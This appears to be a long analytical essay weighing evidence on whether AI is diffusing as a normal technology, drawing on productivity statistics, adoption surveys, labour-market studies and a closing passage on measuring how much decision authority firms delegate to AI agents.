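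Data-centre investment can affect GDP before anyone uses the data centres. Business spending on equipment rose at an annual rate of 21.8% in the third quarter of 2026. But GDP counts only production inside the country. When an American company imports a server for $1 million, investment rises by $1 million, the accountants subtract the same amount for imports, and GDP stays the same. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that the two effects were about equal in that quarter. Computer and software investment therefore explains little of the quarter's growth after subtracting related imports.

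The comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which does add to domestic production. The comparison also helps explain why spending by American consumers and businesses grew by 5.8%, even faster than GDP, because that measure includes imported goods. AI may also have raised GDP through the stock market. *Khaleej Times* reports that richer households, whose shares had gained value before an AI-led selloff, drove most consumer spending. If optimism about AI lifted those shares, it raised demand without making anyone more productive.

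Data centres also raise labour productivity once they operate, because they increase the capital available per hour worked, but extra capital alone does not raise TFP. The neutral rating for TFP growth therefore matters, because TFP growth should eventually rise if AI were making the whole economy more efficient.

Much of the dispute is about how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Recent growth is 0.7 percentage points a year above the 1.5% rate of 2007–2019 but in line with the long-run average, so whether there is a gap to explain depends on the baseline. Even a 0.7-point gap is far smaller than the severalfold acceleration that defines a discontinuous transition.

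### Delays, revisions and missing output

BLS published its first productivity figure for the third quarter of 2026 on 5 November, five weeks after the quarter ended. The figure for the third quarter of 2025 came two months late, in January 2026, because of a 43-day government shutdown, according to the Productivity Institute.

First estimates can also be far off. These are successive BLS estimates of productivity growth, at annual rates, from its January 2026 release, its March release, its August release and the November one:

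| Quarter | First estimate | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Productivity is output divided by hours, so errors in either affect it. The rise from 4.9% to 5.2% came entirely from BLS lowering its count of hours worked, with output unchanged. The November changes mostly reflect a yearly update of the national accounts, which led BLS to revise its productivity figures back to 2021. The first estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 showed productivity growing more than twice as fast as the current figure does.

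Growth figures also change when price estimates are revised, because statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. A lower estimate of prices means a higher estimate of output. In November 2026, BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Its estimate of growth in current dollars rose by only 0.6 points, so about a third of the 0.9-point revision came from lower measured inflation. Much of the revision came from software investment, mainly because BLS had revised its software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). President Trump called the first estimate a purposeful error. Wolfers (2026), in *The Whole GDP Conspiracy Falls Apart on One Word. Maybe Two*, replied that BEA had clearly labelled it an advance estimate.

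Software prices are especially important here because AI may make software both cheaper and better. If the price index doesn't capture an improvement, measured real output won't include it either.

Some statistical methods could hide AI's effects. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced that the bureau would estimate the quantity of portfolio management services from a BLS survey of employment and hours. If AI let the same advisers serve twice as many clients in the same hours, that part of GDP would not show the gain unless BEA made some further adjustment.

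GDP also leaves out most of what people do for themselves. State Street cites a Stanford study of web browsing in more than 200,000 American households, which estimates that generative AI made people more efficient at productive online activities. An hour saved on a tax form at home is valuable, but it adds nothing to GDP unless the person spends the hour on paid work. The Stanford lab plans to add a measure of such gains to its tracker.

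### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can also fall while a new technology is working as intended. Brynjolfsson calls this the productivity J-curve because the line dips before it rises. When firms adopt AI, employees spend time redesigning work, organising data and learning new tools. Statisticians count those hours as input but do not count most of the resulting know-how as output.

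Productivity statistics can understate progress while a firm reorganises around AI and overstate it afterwards. For example, a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a day. It assigns five of them to the reorganisation, and output falls to 95. Measured productivity drops by 5%, even though the firm is building something valuable. Later all 100 workers return to ordinary production and make 110 units. Measured productivity then rises by almost 16%, although the firm produces only 10% more than it did at the start.

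The J-curve makes weak productivity growth harder to interpret. Weak growth may mean that AI is doing little, or that firms are still investing in reorganisation. Without a separate measure of that investment, the theory can explain both low and high productivity growth, which weakens it as evidence for AI's effects. Even a confirmed harvest phase, when the investment begins to raise measured productivity, would not be evidence of a discontinuous transition. Productivity followed much the same course when factories adopted electricity, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to do so with AI.

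### How long a change takes to confirm

Productivity growth varies from year to year even when nothing fundamental has changed, so averaging over several years reduces the noise. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of σ (roughly, its typical distance from the average), the average of n independent years has a standard deviation of σ/√n.

Suppose an observer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of Δ percentage points and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The rise must then be about 2.8 times σ/√n. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84, the margin that gives an 80% chance of detection. Solving for the number of years gives:

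n ≈ (2.8σ / Δ)²

The result depends heavily on σ. A value of 1.3 points is reasonable for a long period that includes recessions, but growth has varied less in recent years. BLS's eleven quarterly growth rates from the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2026 have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If quarters are independent, growth over four quarters varies about half as much, which gives a σ of 0.74.

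| Rise in yearly growth | Time needed if σ is 1.3 | Time needed if σ is 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points, near the low end of Acemoglu's estimate | About 1,300 years | About 430 years |
| 0.5 points | 53 years | 17 years |
| 1 point | 13 years | 4 years |
| 5 points | About 6 months | About 2 months |

National statistics could therefore never confirm an effect as small as Acemoglu's, but within a year they would show a rise of five points, even allowing for the publication delay. The calm-period column is probably too optimistic, since eleven quarters without a recession are too few to predict the next decade. Either way, yearly productivity growth of 2.1% is good evidence that no severalfold rise in growth had begun by September 2026. It is weak evidence about 2027 or 2028, because *AI 2027* also predicts that research will speed up before the wider economy does.

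The formula also assumes a sudden, lasting rise. If AI's contribution builds up gradually, as diffusion implies, detection takes longer. Data revisions add noise, and booms and slumps make successive years less independent than the formula assumes. An observer who picks the starting date after seeing the data will raise more false alarms. Even a confirmed rise would not show that AI caused it.

The assumption that matters most is that the observer knows the old growth rate exactly. If that rate is instead estimated from all the years since 1947, with σ at 1.3, confirming a one-point rise takes about 16 years instead of 13. If it is estimated from only the twelve years between 2007 and 2019, no amount of later data would be enough, because the baseline is too uncertain. The actual rise since 2019, from 1.5% to 2.2%, is smaller than one point and covers less than seven years. On the same assumptions,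 chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

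## Adoption curves in surveys of firms and people

Surveys of AI use can show a change before productivity statistics do, but their estimates of US adoption in late 2025 range from 18% to 78%, depending on what each survey counted. Even accurate data from the early part of an adoption curve reveal little about the level adoption will finally reach.

### The S-shaped curve

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. Few people use them at first, then the number of users multiplies, and growth slows as non-users become scarce. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

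A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

A(t) is the share of people or firms using the technology at time t, and K is the ceiling. The early growth rate is r, and m is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half the ceiling and begins to slow. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, so the formula reduces to exponential growth, K × e^(−rm) × e^(rt). K and m then affect the curve only through its starting level, K × e^(−rm). A low ceiling with an early midpoint can therefore produce the same early data as a high ceiling with a late midpoint.

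The table shows three technologies that start at 1% and would double their users every year if nothing slowed them.

| Year | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 90% | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 13.7% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 15.4% | 37.6% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 18.6% | 66.8% | Impossible |

After two years, adoption of the three technologies differs by half a percentage point, which ordinary survey error could hide. Yet the technology with the 20% ceiling reaches its midpoint after 4.2 years, and the one with the 90% ceiling after 6.5 years.

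*After the ChatGPT Moment*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, fitted such a curve to data from Ramp, a company that issues corporate payment cards. The share of businesses paying for AI was then approaching 40%, and the fit, which Epoch AI called naive, implied about 80% by 2028. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that the share had passed half by September 2026. That is consistent with the forecast, but also with adoption levelling off well below 80%.

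### The Census Bureau's survey of firms

The longest frequent series on American firms comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau surveys a different sixth of its sample of 1.2 million businesses every two weeks, so each firm is surveyed about every 12 weeks. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) counted about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025.

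The Census Bureau originally asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in September 2025. The Economic Innovation Group considers this question restrictive because it leaves out uses such as writing marketing material or organising tax records. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use "in any of its business functions". The share answering yes to the new question rose from 17.3% that month to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

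If the two series are joined, adoption appears to rise from 10% to 17% in two months. Much of that jump came from the change in the question's wording. A manufacturer that used AI only for marketing should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Some of the jump is probably real growth, because a government shutdown left a gap between the two series. A single multiplier can't convert one series into the other. Allen found that reported use jumped by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing.

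The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026. Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference to the total.

Growth sped up within the series that began in November 2025. Six rounds cover the whole sample once, so averages over six rounds are steadier than single results. Adoption averaged 17.9% in the first 12 weeks, then 18.9%, 20.8% and 23.3% in the next three 12-week periods, which are rises of about 6%, 10% and 12%. Percentage growth can only fall on a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling, so better products may have changed the curve as firms moved along it. That is another reason to distrust forecasts from a fitted curve. The acceleration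 is not very striking, because a rise of 12% in 12 weeks comes to about 64% a year, slightly less than the 68% growth in adoption on the old question in the year to September 2025.

A temporary dip in adoption can also be mistaken for the top of the S-curve. Willison recalls a September 2025 chart by the investment firm Apollo Global Management that showed AI use among the largest companies slipping from about 14% to 12%. On the broader survey question, use among firms with at least 250 employees then rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October.

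If AI were breaking from gradual diffusion across ordinary businesses, adoption should run far ahead of what managers had planned, and by mid-2026 it had not. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on a special supplement to the Census survey, found that firms questioned between November 2025 and January 2026 expected adoption to reach 22% within six months. In July 2026 it was just under that. TechInformed reports that adoption had previously run below firms' expectations and then above them.

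### Counting workers, firms and accounts

Several surveys covered the same few months and produced very different figures.

| What the survey counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI, each counted equally (Census Bureau) | 18% | December 2025 |
| Firms using AI, weighted by employment (Census supplement) | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Workers using generative AI for their jobs (Real-Time Population Survey) | 41% | November 2025 |
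| Firms using large language models, weighted by employment (Atlanta Fed survey of executives) | 54% | November 2025 |
| Firms using any AI, weighted by employment (Atlanta Fed survey of executives) | 78% | November 2025 |

Allen thinks the surveys' estimates differ mainly because they sample and count different things. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers, and large firms use AI more. But weighting by employment raises the Census figure by only 14 points, about a quarter of the 60-point gap between it and the highest estimate. Wording and the choice of respondents therefore probably matter more than Allen suggests, though he does mention that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

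For individuals, the best series comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* that the share using generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The share rose by 9.9 percentage points in the first year and 7.2 in the next three quarters, an almost constant pace. An S-curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so use by individuals may be about halfway to its ceiling, though eight quarters of data are too few to be confident.

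Workers counted as users in this survey may use AI very little. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Over the preceding year, daily use grew by 32% and any use by 31%, so it is not clear that the typical user was using it more heavily.

Companies' user counts are more current than surveys, but each covers only one product, whose growth can level off while people continue to take up the technology. ChatGPT went from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. Its growth may then have slowed, though Epoch AI could not rule out noise in the data. Between August and November, monthly users of Google's Gemini grew by about 30% and ChatGPT's by 5%.

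### Personal computers and the internet

Researchers compare technologies from different decades by plotting adoption against years since launch. Generative AI had reached nearly 40% of working-age American adults by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to the first results of Bick, Blandin and Deming (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Their current series gives 44.6% for the third quarter of 2024. The internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer 20% after three. At work alone, generative AI spread only about as fast as the personal computer had.

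Epoch AI compared the spread of ChatGPT with that of earlier technologies. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households, and the telephone about six. Later technologies spread faster, and if that trend had continued to 2022, a new product would take about eight years to reach 10% of the population and ten and a half to reach 30%. ChatGPT took just under two years to reach 10% of Americans as weekly users, and about six more months to reach 30%.

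The starting date is debatable, because language models existed before ChatGPT. Epoch AI calculates that starting with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, would add only two years, which still leaves AI ahead of the trend. Deciding what counts as adoption is harder. A household had to buy a computer or have its walls wired for electricity, whereas anyone with a phone can open a free chatbot. In April 2025, only about 5% of ChatGPT users paid for a subscription. The curves therefore compare purchases of earlier technologies with mostly free use of AI.

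### Access and deep use

Narayanan and Kapoor object that people can get access to AI instantly without using it deeply. In one of his slides, Narayanan writes "Adoption happens at human speed" and cites the small share of work hours that AI assisted. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives an example from a single product. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone was using them. The models were available to people who already had ChatGPT open, so habit and confusion must have held users back rather than a lack of equipment.

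The consulting firm McKinsey found a similar gap inside companies when it surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Across all sizes, 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on operating profit, about the same as the year before.

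The share of respondents who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its impact significant also stayed at about 6%. This measure is a useful check because a yes-or-no question about profit could miss progress. A firm whose gain from AI grew from 1% of profit to 4% would answer yes both times. Nearly three-quarters of the 6% had fundamentally redesigned how they work, against a quarter of the other respondents. This fits the electric-factory story, although successful firms may also be more willing to reorganise. The respondents reported on their own employers and were not a random sample of firms, so the changes from year to year are more reliable than the levels.

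Goldman Sachs found an even wider gap among graduates of its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of the graduates used AI in August 2026 but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that software delivered over an existing internet avoids many of the old delays. Generative AI reached in two years a level of use that took computers and the internet more than five, and The Decoder says the likely reason is that the digital infrastructure already existed. Improvements also spread quickly. Epoch AI found that developers who pay to build on Anthropic's models move almost all their use to the newest one within two months. A factory owner who wanted a better motor had to buy and install it, but a company that has connected its systems to an AI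 model can often replace the model without starting again.

The use of "thinking" models also supports this reply. It rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing automatically between quick answers and slower "thinking" ones, so a product change overcame a barrier that had looked like human habit. Future systems might remove other barriers, for instance by learning a firm's procedures without months of setup.

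The reply is convincing about installation and upgrades, but much less so about reorganisation. Heavy use can also be expensive even when AI is cheap to deliver, and one in five respondents told McKinsey that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. So far the evidence supports the view that organisations get access to AI quickly but integrate it slowly, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor predict. It does not show that integration will stay slow if AI becomes able to do more of that work.

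### An abnormal adoption pattern

Both views predict that more people will try chatbots, so growth in that number is almost no evidence for one over the other. Rapid, deep use in regulated or high-stakes work would be far more surprising on the normal-technology view, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety demands, laws and professional norms to slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm.

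Sector totals cannot show such a change. In early October 2026, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the 24.6% of all firms. Finance is also heavily regulated, yet Allen reports that 30% of financial firms used AI in late 2025, well above the national rate. These figures count a clinic that drafts letters with AI the same as one that relies on it to choose treatments. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, with sales among the most common.

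Task-level data are more revealing. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of their main tasks they used generative AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". Two-fifths of tasks had adoption rates above 20%, but none exceeded 70%. Rates were lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual activity or direct contact with people or equipment. They suggest that liability may limit use in the parts of this work that concern care or safety.

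AI would appear to be departing from the course of a normal technology if the share of hospitals that rely on it for most treatment decisions rose from 2% to 50% in two years, and the law and the staff's duties changed just as fast. Such a jump would be very unlikely under gradual diffusion, particularly if the hospitals also let AI act without a doctor's approval. The absence of a jump is weaker evidence against a discontinuous transition, because in *AI 2027* research speeds up first.

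## How much of the work AI does: hours, tasks and employment

The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much work it does. The share of labour performed by AI would be a better one, but people use that phrase for at least four quantities: the share of working hours in which someone uses AI, the share of tasks AI completes alone, AI's share of total spending on wages and AI, and the share of jobs that employers no longer fill because of AI. In a single workplace, the largest of these can be 30 times the smallest.

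### One office, four answers

A hypothetical insurance office has 11 employees, who each work 40 hours a week. Every week they answer 600 short queries, which take two minutes each, and settle 400 claims, which take 63 minutes each, for a total of 440 hours.

The office then buys an AI system that answers every query by itself and helps with some of the claims, which now take 60 minutes on average. The remaining work fills 400 hours, so when one employee retires, the manager doesn't replace her. The other ten use AI in 120 of those hours. They cost $20,000 a week, and the AI system costs $400.

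| Meaning | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in which a person uses AI | 120 of 400 hours | 30% |
| Tasks AI completes alone | 600 of 1,000 tasks | 60% |
| Share of wages plus AI spending | $400 of $20,400 | 2% |
| Jobs no longer filled | 1 of 11 jobs | 9% |

The 60% figure is high because it counts a two-minute query the same as an hour-long claim. Weighted by the time people used to need for them, the tasks that AI completes alone account for 20 of 440 hours, or less than 5%. The first measure leaves out those 20 hours because nobody is using the system when it answers a query.

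The spending share depends on the price of AI. If AI did half of all work at a hundredth of the price of human labor, it would account for about 1% of the spending. The jobs measure depends on demand for the office's work. If lower costs brought the office 10% more business, it would need all 11 people again, and the last row would fall to zero even though AI was doing at least as much work as before.

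Surveys can measure how many work hours involve AI, and payroll records give some indication of its effect on employment. Tasks that AI completes alone are harder to observe across an economy, although researchers have tested AI on whole freelance projects.

### Hours assisted and hours saved

The best national estimates of hours come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online panel survey weighted to match the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours, up from 4.1% in late 2024. The earlier figure is imprecise, because Bick, Blandin and Deming originally gave a range of 1% to 5%.

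To estimate time saved, they ask people who used AI that week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. Non-users count as zero. On this measure, AI saved 1.4% of work hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. In a 40-hour week, 2.2% is about 50 minutes averaged across all workers, or a little over two hours for each person who used AI. Since AI assisted 6.3% of work hours, this suggests that people save roughly 20 minutes per hour of AI use.

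If workers turned all the saved time into extra output, AI would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth over this period. But the gain is not accelerating. The share of hours saved rose by 0.4 percentage points in the first six months of the series and by slightly less in the following year, while AI models improved considerably. The share grew faster in some occupations, such as business and finance, where FRED shows it rising from 1.5% to 3.2% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026.

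People may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI. The top answer is "more than 4" hours, so someone who saved 20 hours in a week gives the same answer as someone who saved five. More seriously for detecting a break, the survey covers only what people do with AI themselves. If a company lets AI handle its customer calls without staff, the remaining employees may truthfully report that they saved no time. The survey could therefore miss a shift from assistance to full automation.

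### Young workers in exposed occupations

Such a shift might appear in employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over their tasks, and divided them into five groups.

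Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, they would have had 110 young workers at the end for every 100 at the start, but they had 89. The much-quoted 19% is this shortfall (21 out of 110), not the fall in employment. In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

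Older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The shortfall among young workers came from weaker hiring, as their departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their whole shortfall equals at most about 1.2% of jobs, even if AI caused all of it.

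The best evidence that AI is responsible for the fall in young workers' employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which users mostly delegate tasks from those in which they mostly work through tasks with the AI. Employment of young workers fell where delegation was common, but did not fall in the same way where AI mainly complemented people.

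This evidence is weaker than it seems, because chat logs are a poor guide to occupations. Bick and colleagues point out that software classifies chats by their text, usually without information about the user's job, so a lawyer who polishes a contract would look like an editor. The software classifies more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written materials, a task that belongs to occupations employing only 2.4% of workers. Exposure scores are also a weak guide, explaining between 5% and 53% of the differences in actual AI use between occupations, depending on the score. Clerical jobs, for instance, tend to have high scores but relatively low use.

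Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other differences between them. These are the results for workers aged 22 to 25, from firms in the data since 2018:

| Adjustment | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
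| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

With all three adjustments, the estimate is no longer statistically significant (95% confidence interval of about −19 to +3 points). It is unclear whether adjusting for education is right. If graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, the adjustment removes a distortion. But if AI is best at replacing the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, it removes part of AI's real effect.

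Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed and unexposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

### The explanation from remote work

Working from home spread through many of the same occupations shortly before generative AI did. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that working from home explains much of the fall in junior hiring. New employees are harder to supervise and slower to learn when their colleagues are elsewhere, so a firm with remote staff has more reason to hire people who already know the job.

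Lambert and Schindler assembled records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Occupations' exposure to AI and their suitability for remote work had a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When the researchers tested the two measures separately, each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires from occupations that scored low on it to those that scored high. When they tested both together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

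A correlation that high makes it hard to separate the two causes, and an analysis can attribute the effect of one to whichever is better measured. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the measurement of AI exposure would have to be implausibly bad to produce their result. They also found that employers that had actually offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022 later shifted their hiring away from juniors by similar amounts.

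The timing also supports them. Harvard economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, which suggested to him that remote work was the more likely cause.

Yet when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, their gap shrank by less than three points. One study counts young employees, while the other measures the junior share of hires, and the payroll data run into 2026. Remote work explains the start of the decline better than AI does. It is less clear why its effect would still be growing in mid-2026, although a change in hiring takes years to alter the make-up of a workforce. Both probably contribute to the decline, and the evidence does not support attributing the whole 19% to AI.

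### Graduates in 2026 and chatbot users in Denmark

If AI were shutting young people out of work altogether, unemployment among new graduates should have jumped by now. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in Current Population Survey data from June to August 2026. They chose summer because graduates' unemployment is especially high then, and 2026 because it might be the first year when enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show.

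Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The young graduates' unemployment rate was 7.3%, higher than a year earlier but within its normal range, according to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate showed no significant increase in 2026 either. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work.

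A household survey includes few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest effect. The result is also compatible with the payroll study. Total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses. Young people who cannot find work as programmers may be taking other jobs, perhaps worse ones, which would not raise the unemployment rate.

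These American studies all infer AI's effect from a person's occupation or year of graduation. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) instead asked Danish workers whether they and their employers used AI chatbots, and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. Their late 2024 survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect first. They compared users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

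Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot use had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2%. The first version of the study had ruled out effects above 1% (FlowingData, 2025). Young people's employment had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but firms that encouraged chatbot use did not drive the decline, which is evidence against the idea that employers replaced junior workers with chatbots.

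Work did change inside those firms. Most chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted AI had taken on entirely new tasks because of it, compared with 8% at other workplaces. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation.

The Danish study is the strongest evidence against large early effects on pay and hours, but its records end in December 2024, before AI agents came into wide use. Because it compares firms, it also misses effects shared by the firms being compared, such as a fall in prices that hurts every firm in an industry.

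### How full employment can hide automation

Gradual diffusion of a technology has always produced losses in particular groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research on freelance work that found demand for writing and translation dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Both sides of the debate over whether AI is a normal technology expect such shifts before strong AGI, so a 19% gap for young workers in exposed jobs barely favors either side (its likelihood ratio is close to one), even if AI turns out to have caused it.

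Steady employment is not decisive either. Suppose 100 people do all the work in an economy, and AI takes over half of it. People spend the freed hours on new tasks that are now worth paying for. All 100 still have full-time jobs, but if we measure work by the human time it would take, AI does 50 units out of 150, or a third. If AI then takes over half of people's work again, and they again fill the time with new tasks, AI does half of all the work and employment still hasn't changed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in Asterisk that machines already do vastly more physical work than all humans combined.

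Because the set of tasks grows, any figure for AI's share of work also depends on which list of tasks is used. On the original list, AI does half the work after the first round and might do three-quarters after the second, if half the tasks it takes over in the second round are on that list. On a list updated to include new tasks, its share is a third after the first round and half after the second. Readers might expect mass unemployment if they see only the figures for the original list, or conclude that AI has done nothing if they see only employment figures.

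### When displaced workers have nowhere to move

New tasks keep people in work only while people can do them better or more cheaply than AI. Strong AGI would remove that advantage. The distinctive sign would be AI doing new tasks as they appear, so that displaced workers in many occupations at once have no new work to move to.

Researchers could track how long people keep the new tasks that AI creates. Danish chatbot users described new work such as checking AI's output and writing rules for its use. Repeating the survey every year could show whether people were still doing that work or had lost it to AI within months. If AI is a normal technology, a short and shrinking interval between a task's appearance and its automation would be far more surprising than another fall in junior hiring.

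In 2025, EIG's *All Quiet on the AI Front* checked whether people in jobs exposed to AI were unemployed, switching occupations or leaving the labour force. It used five measures of exposure and found no clear disruption. The newer payroll data also show that workers had jobs to move into. Employment of young workers grew by about 10% in less exposed occupations, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about as much in the most exposed ones.

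Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. In the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix changed at about the same pace as it did after computers and the internet arrived, according to Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market* (2025). This measure is good at detecting disruption that hits some occupations harder than others. But AI that could do almost everything might shrink all occupations together and leave the mix unchanged, so researchers would also have to track the share of adults in work.

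A deep recession also leaves laid-off workers in many occupations unable to find comparable jobs, but output falls with employment. If AI were taking over the work, output would keep growing. Suppose the share of laid-off workers who found a comparable job within a year fell from 70% to 30% in accounting, sales, design and logistics, while national output growth sped up. Neither a recession nor remote work would explain that combination, and it would be very unlikely to happen within two or three years if AI were spreading gradually.

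## How much decision authority is delegated to AI agents

An AI system's delegated authority consists of the decisions and actions it may take without a person approving each one. A model that drafts every contract in a law firm has almost no authority if a lawyer must approve each clause, while a crude spam filter that deletes messages without asking has some. Capability tests and counts of users or working hours therefore cannot measure how much authority AI has.

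*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers choose how autonomous an agent is when they design it. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement, which makes it separate from capability. A program that runs calculations all day without supervision is highly autonomous even if it can do nothing else, while a far more capable agent with many tools has little autonomy if it must keep asking what to do.

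Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI without approving every action. They think requiring approval each time would remove most of the benefit of automation, so either reviewers would approve actions without checking them or less careful competitors would win. They prefer audits, live monitoring, strict limits on access and automatic shutdown when something goes wrong. More automatic approval is therefore compatible with their view, as long as people can still step in.

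"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that companies will always be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish. It expects the risks to provide "a natural check against ceding too much control", because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. This argument is strongest when the company that delegates also suffers the consequences of the mistakes. When others suffer them, as in the early steamboat and meatpacking industries, the paper relies on regulation to restore the company's incentive to keep AI under control.

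### Measuring authority

Consider an agent that pays a company's supplier invoices. Its authority has at least six measurable dimensions, and each measure can mislead.

| Dimension | Measure for the invoice agent | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time between human interventions | Typical and longest time the agent runs without human input | Slow software lengthens it |
| Automatic approval | Share of payments that no person approves | Small payments dominate the count |
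| Spending limits | Largest payment and largest daily total | A limit on each payment does not limit the total |
| Reversibility | Share of mistaken payments the company could recover | Recovery may be possible but slow |
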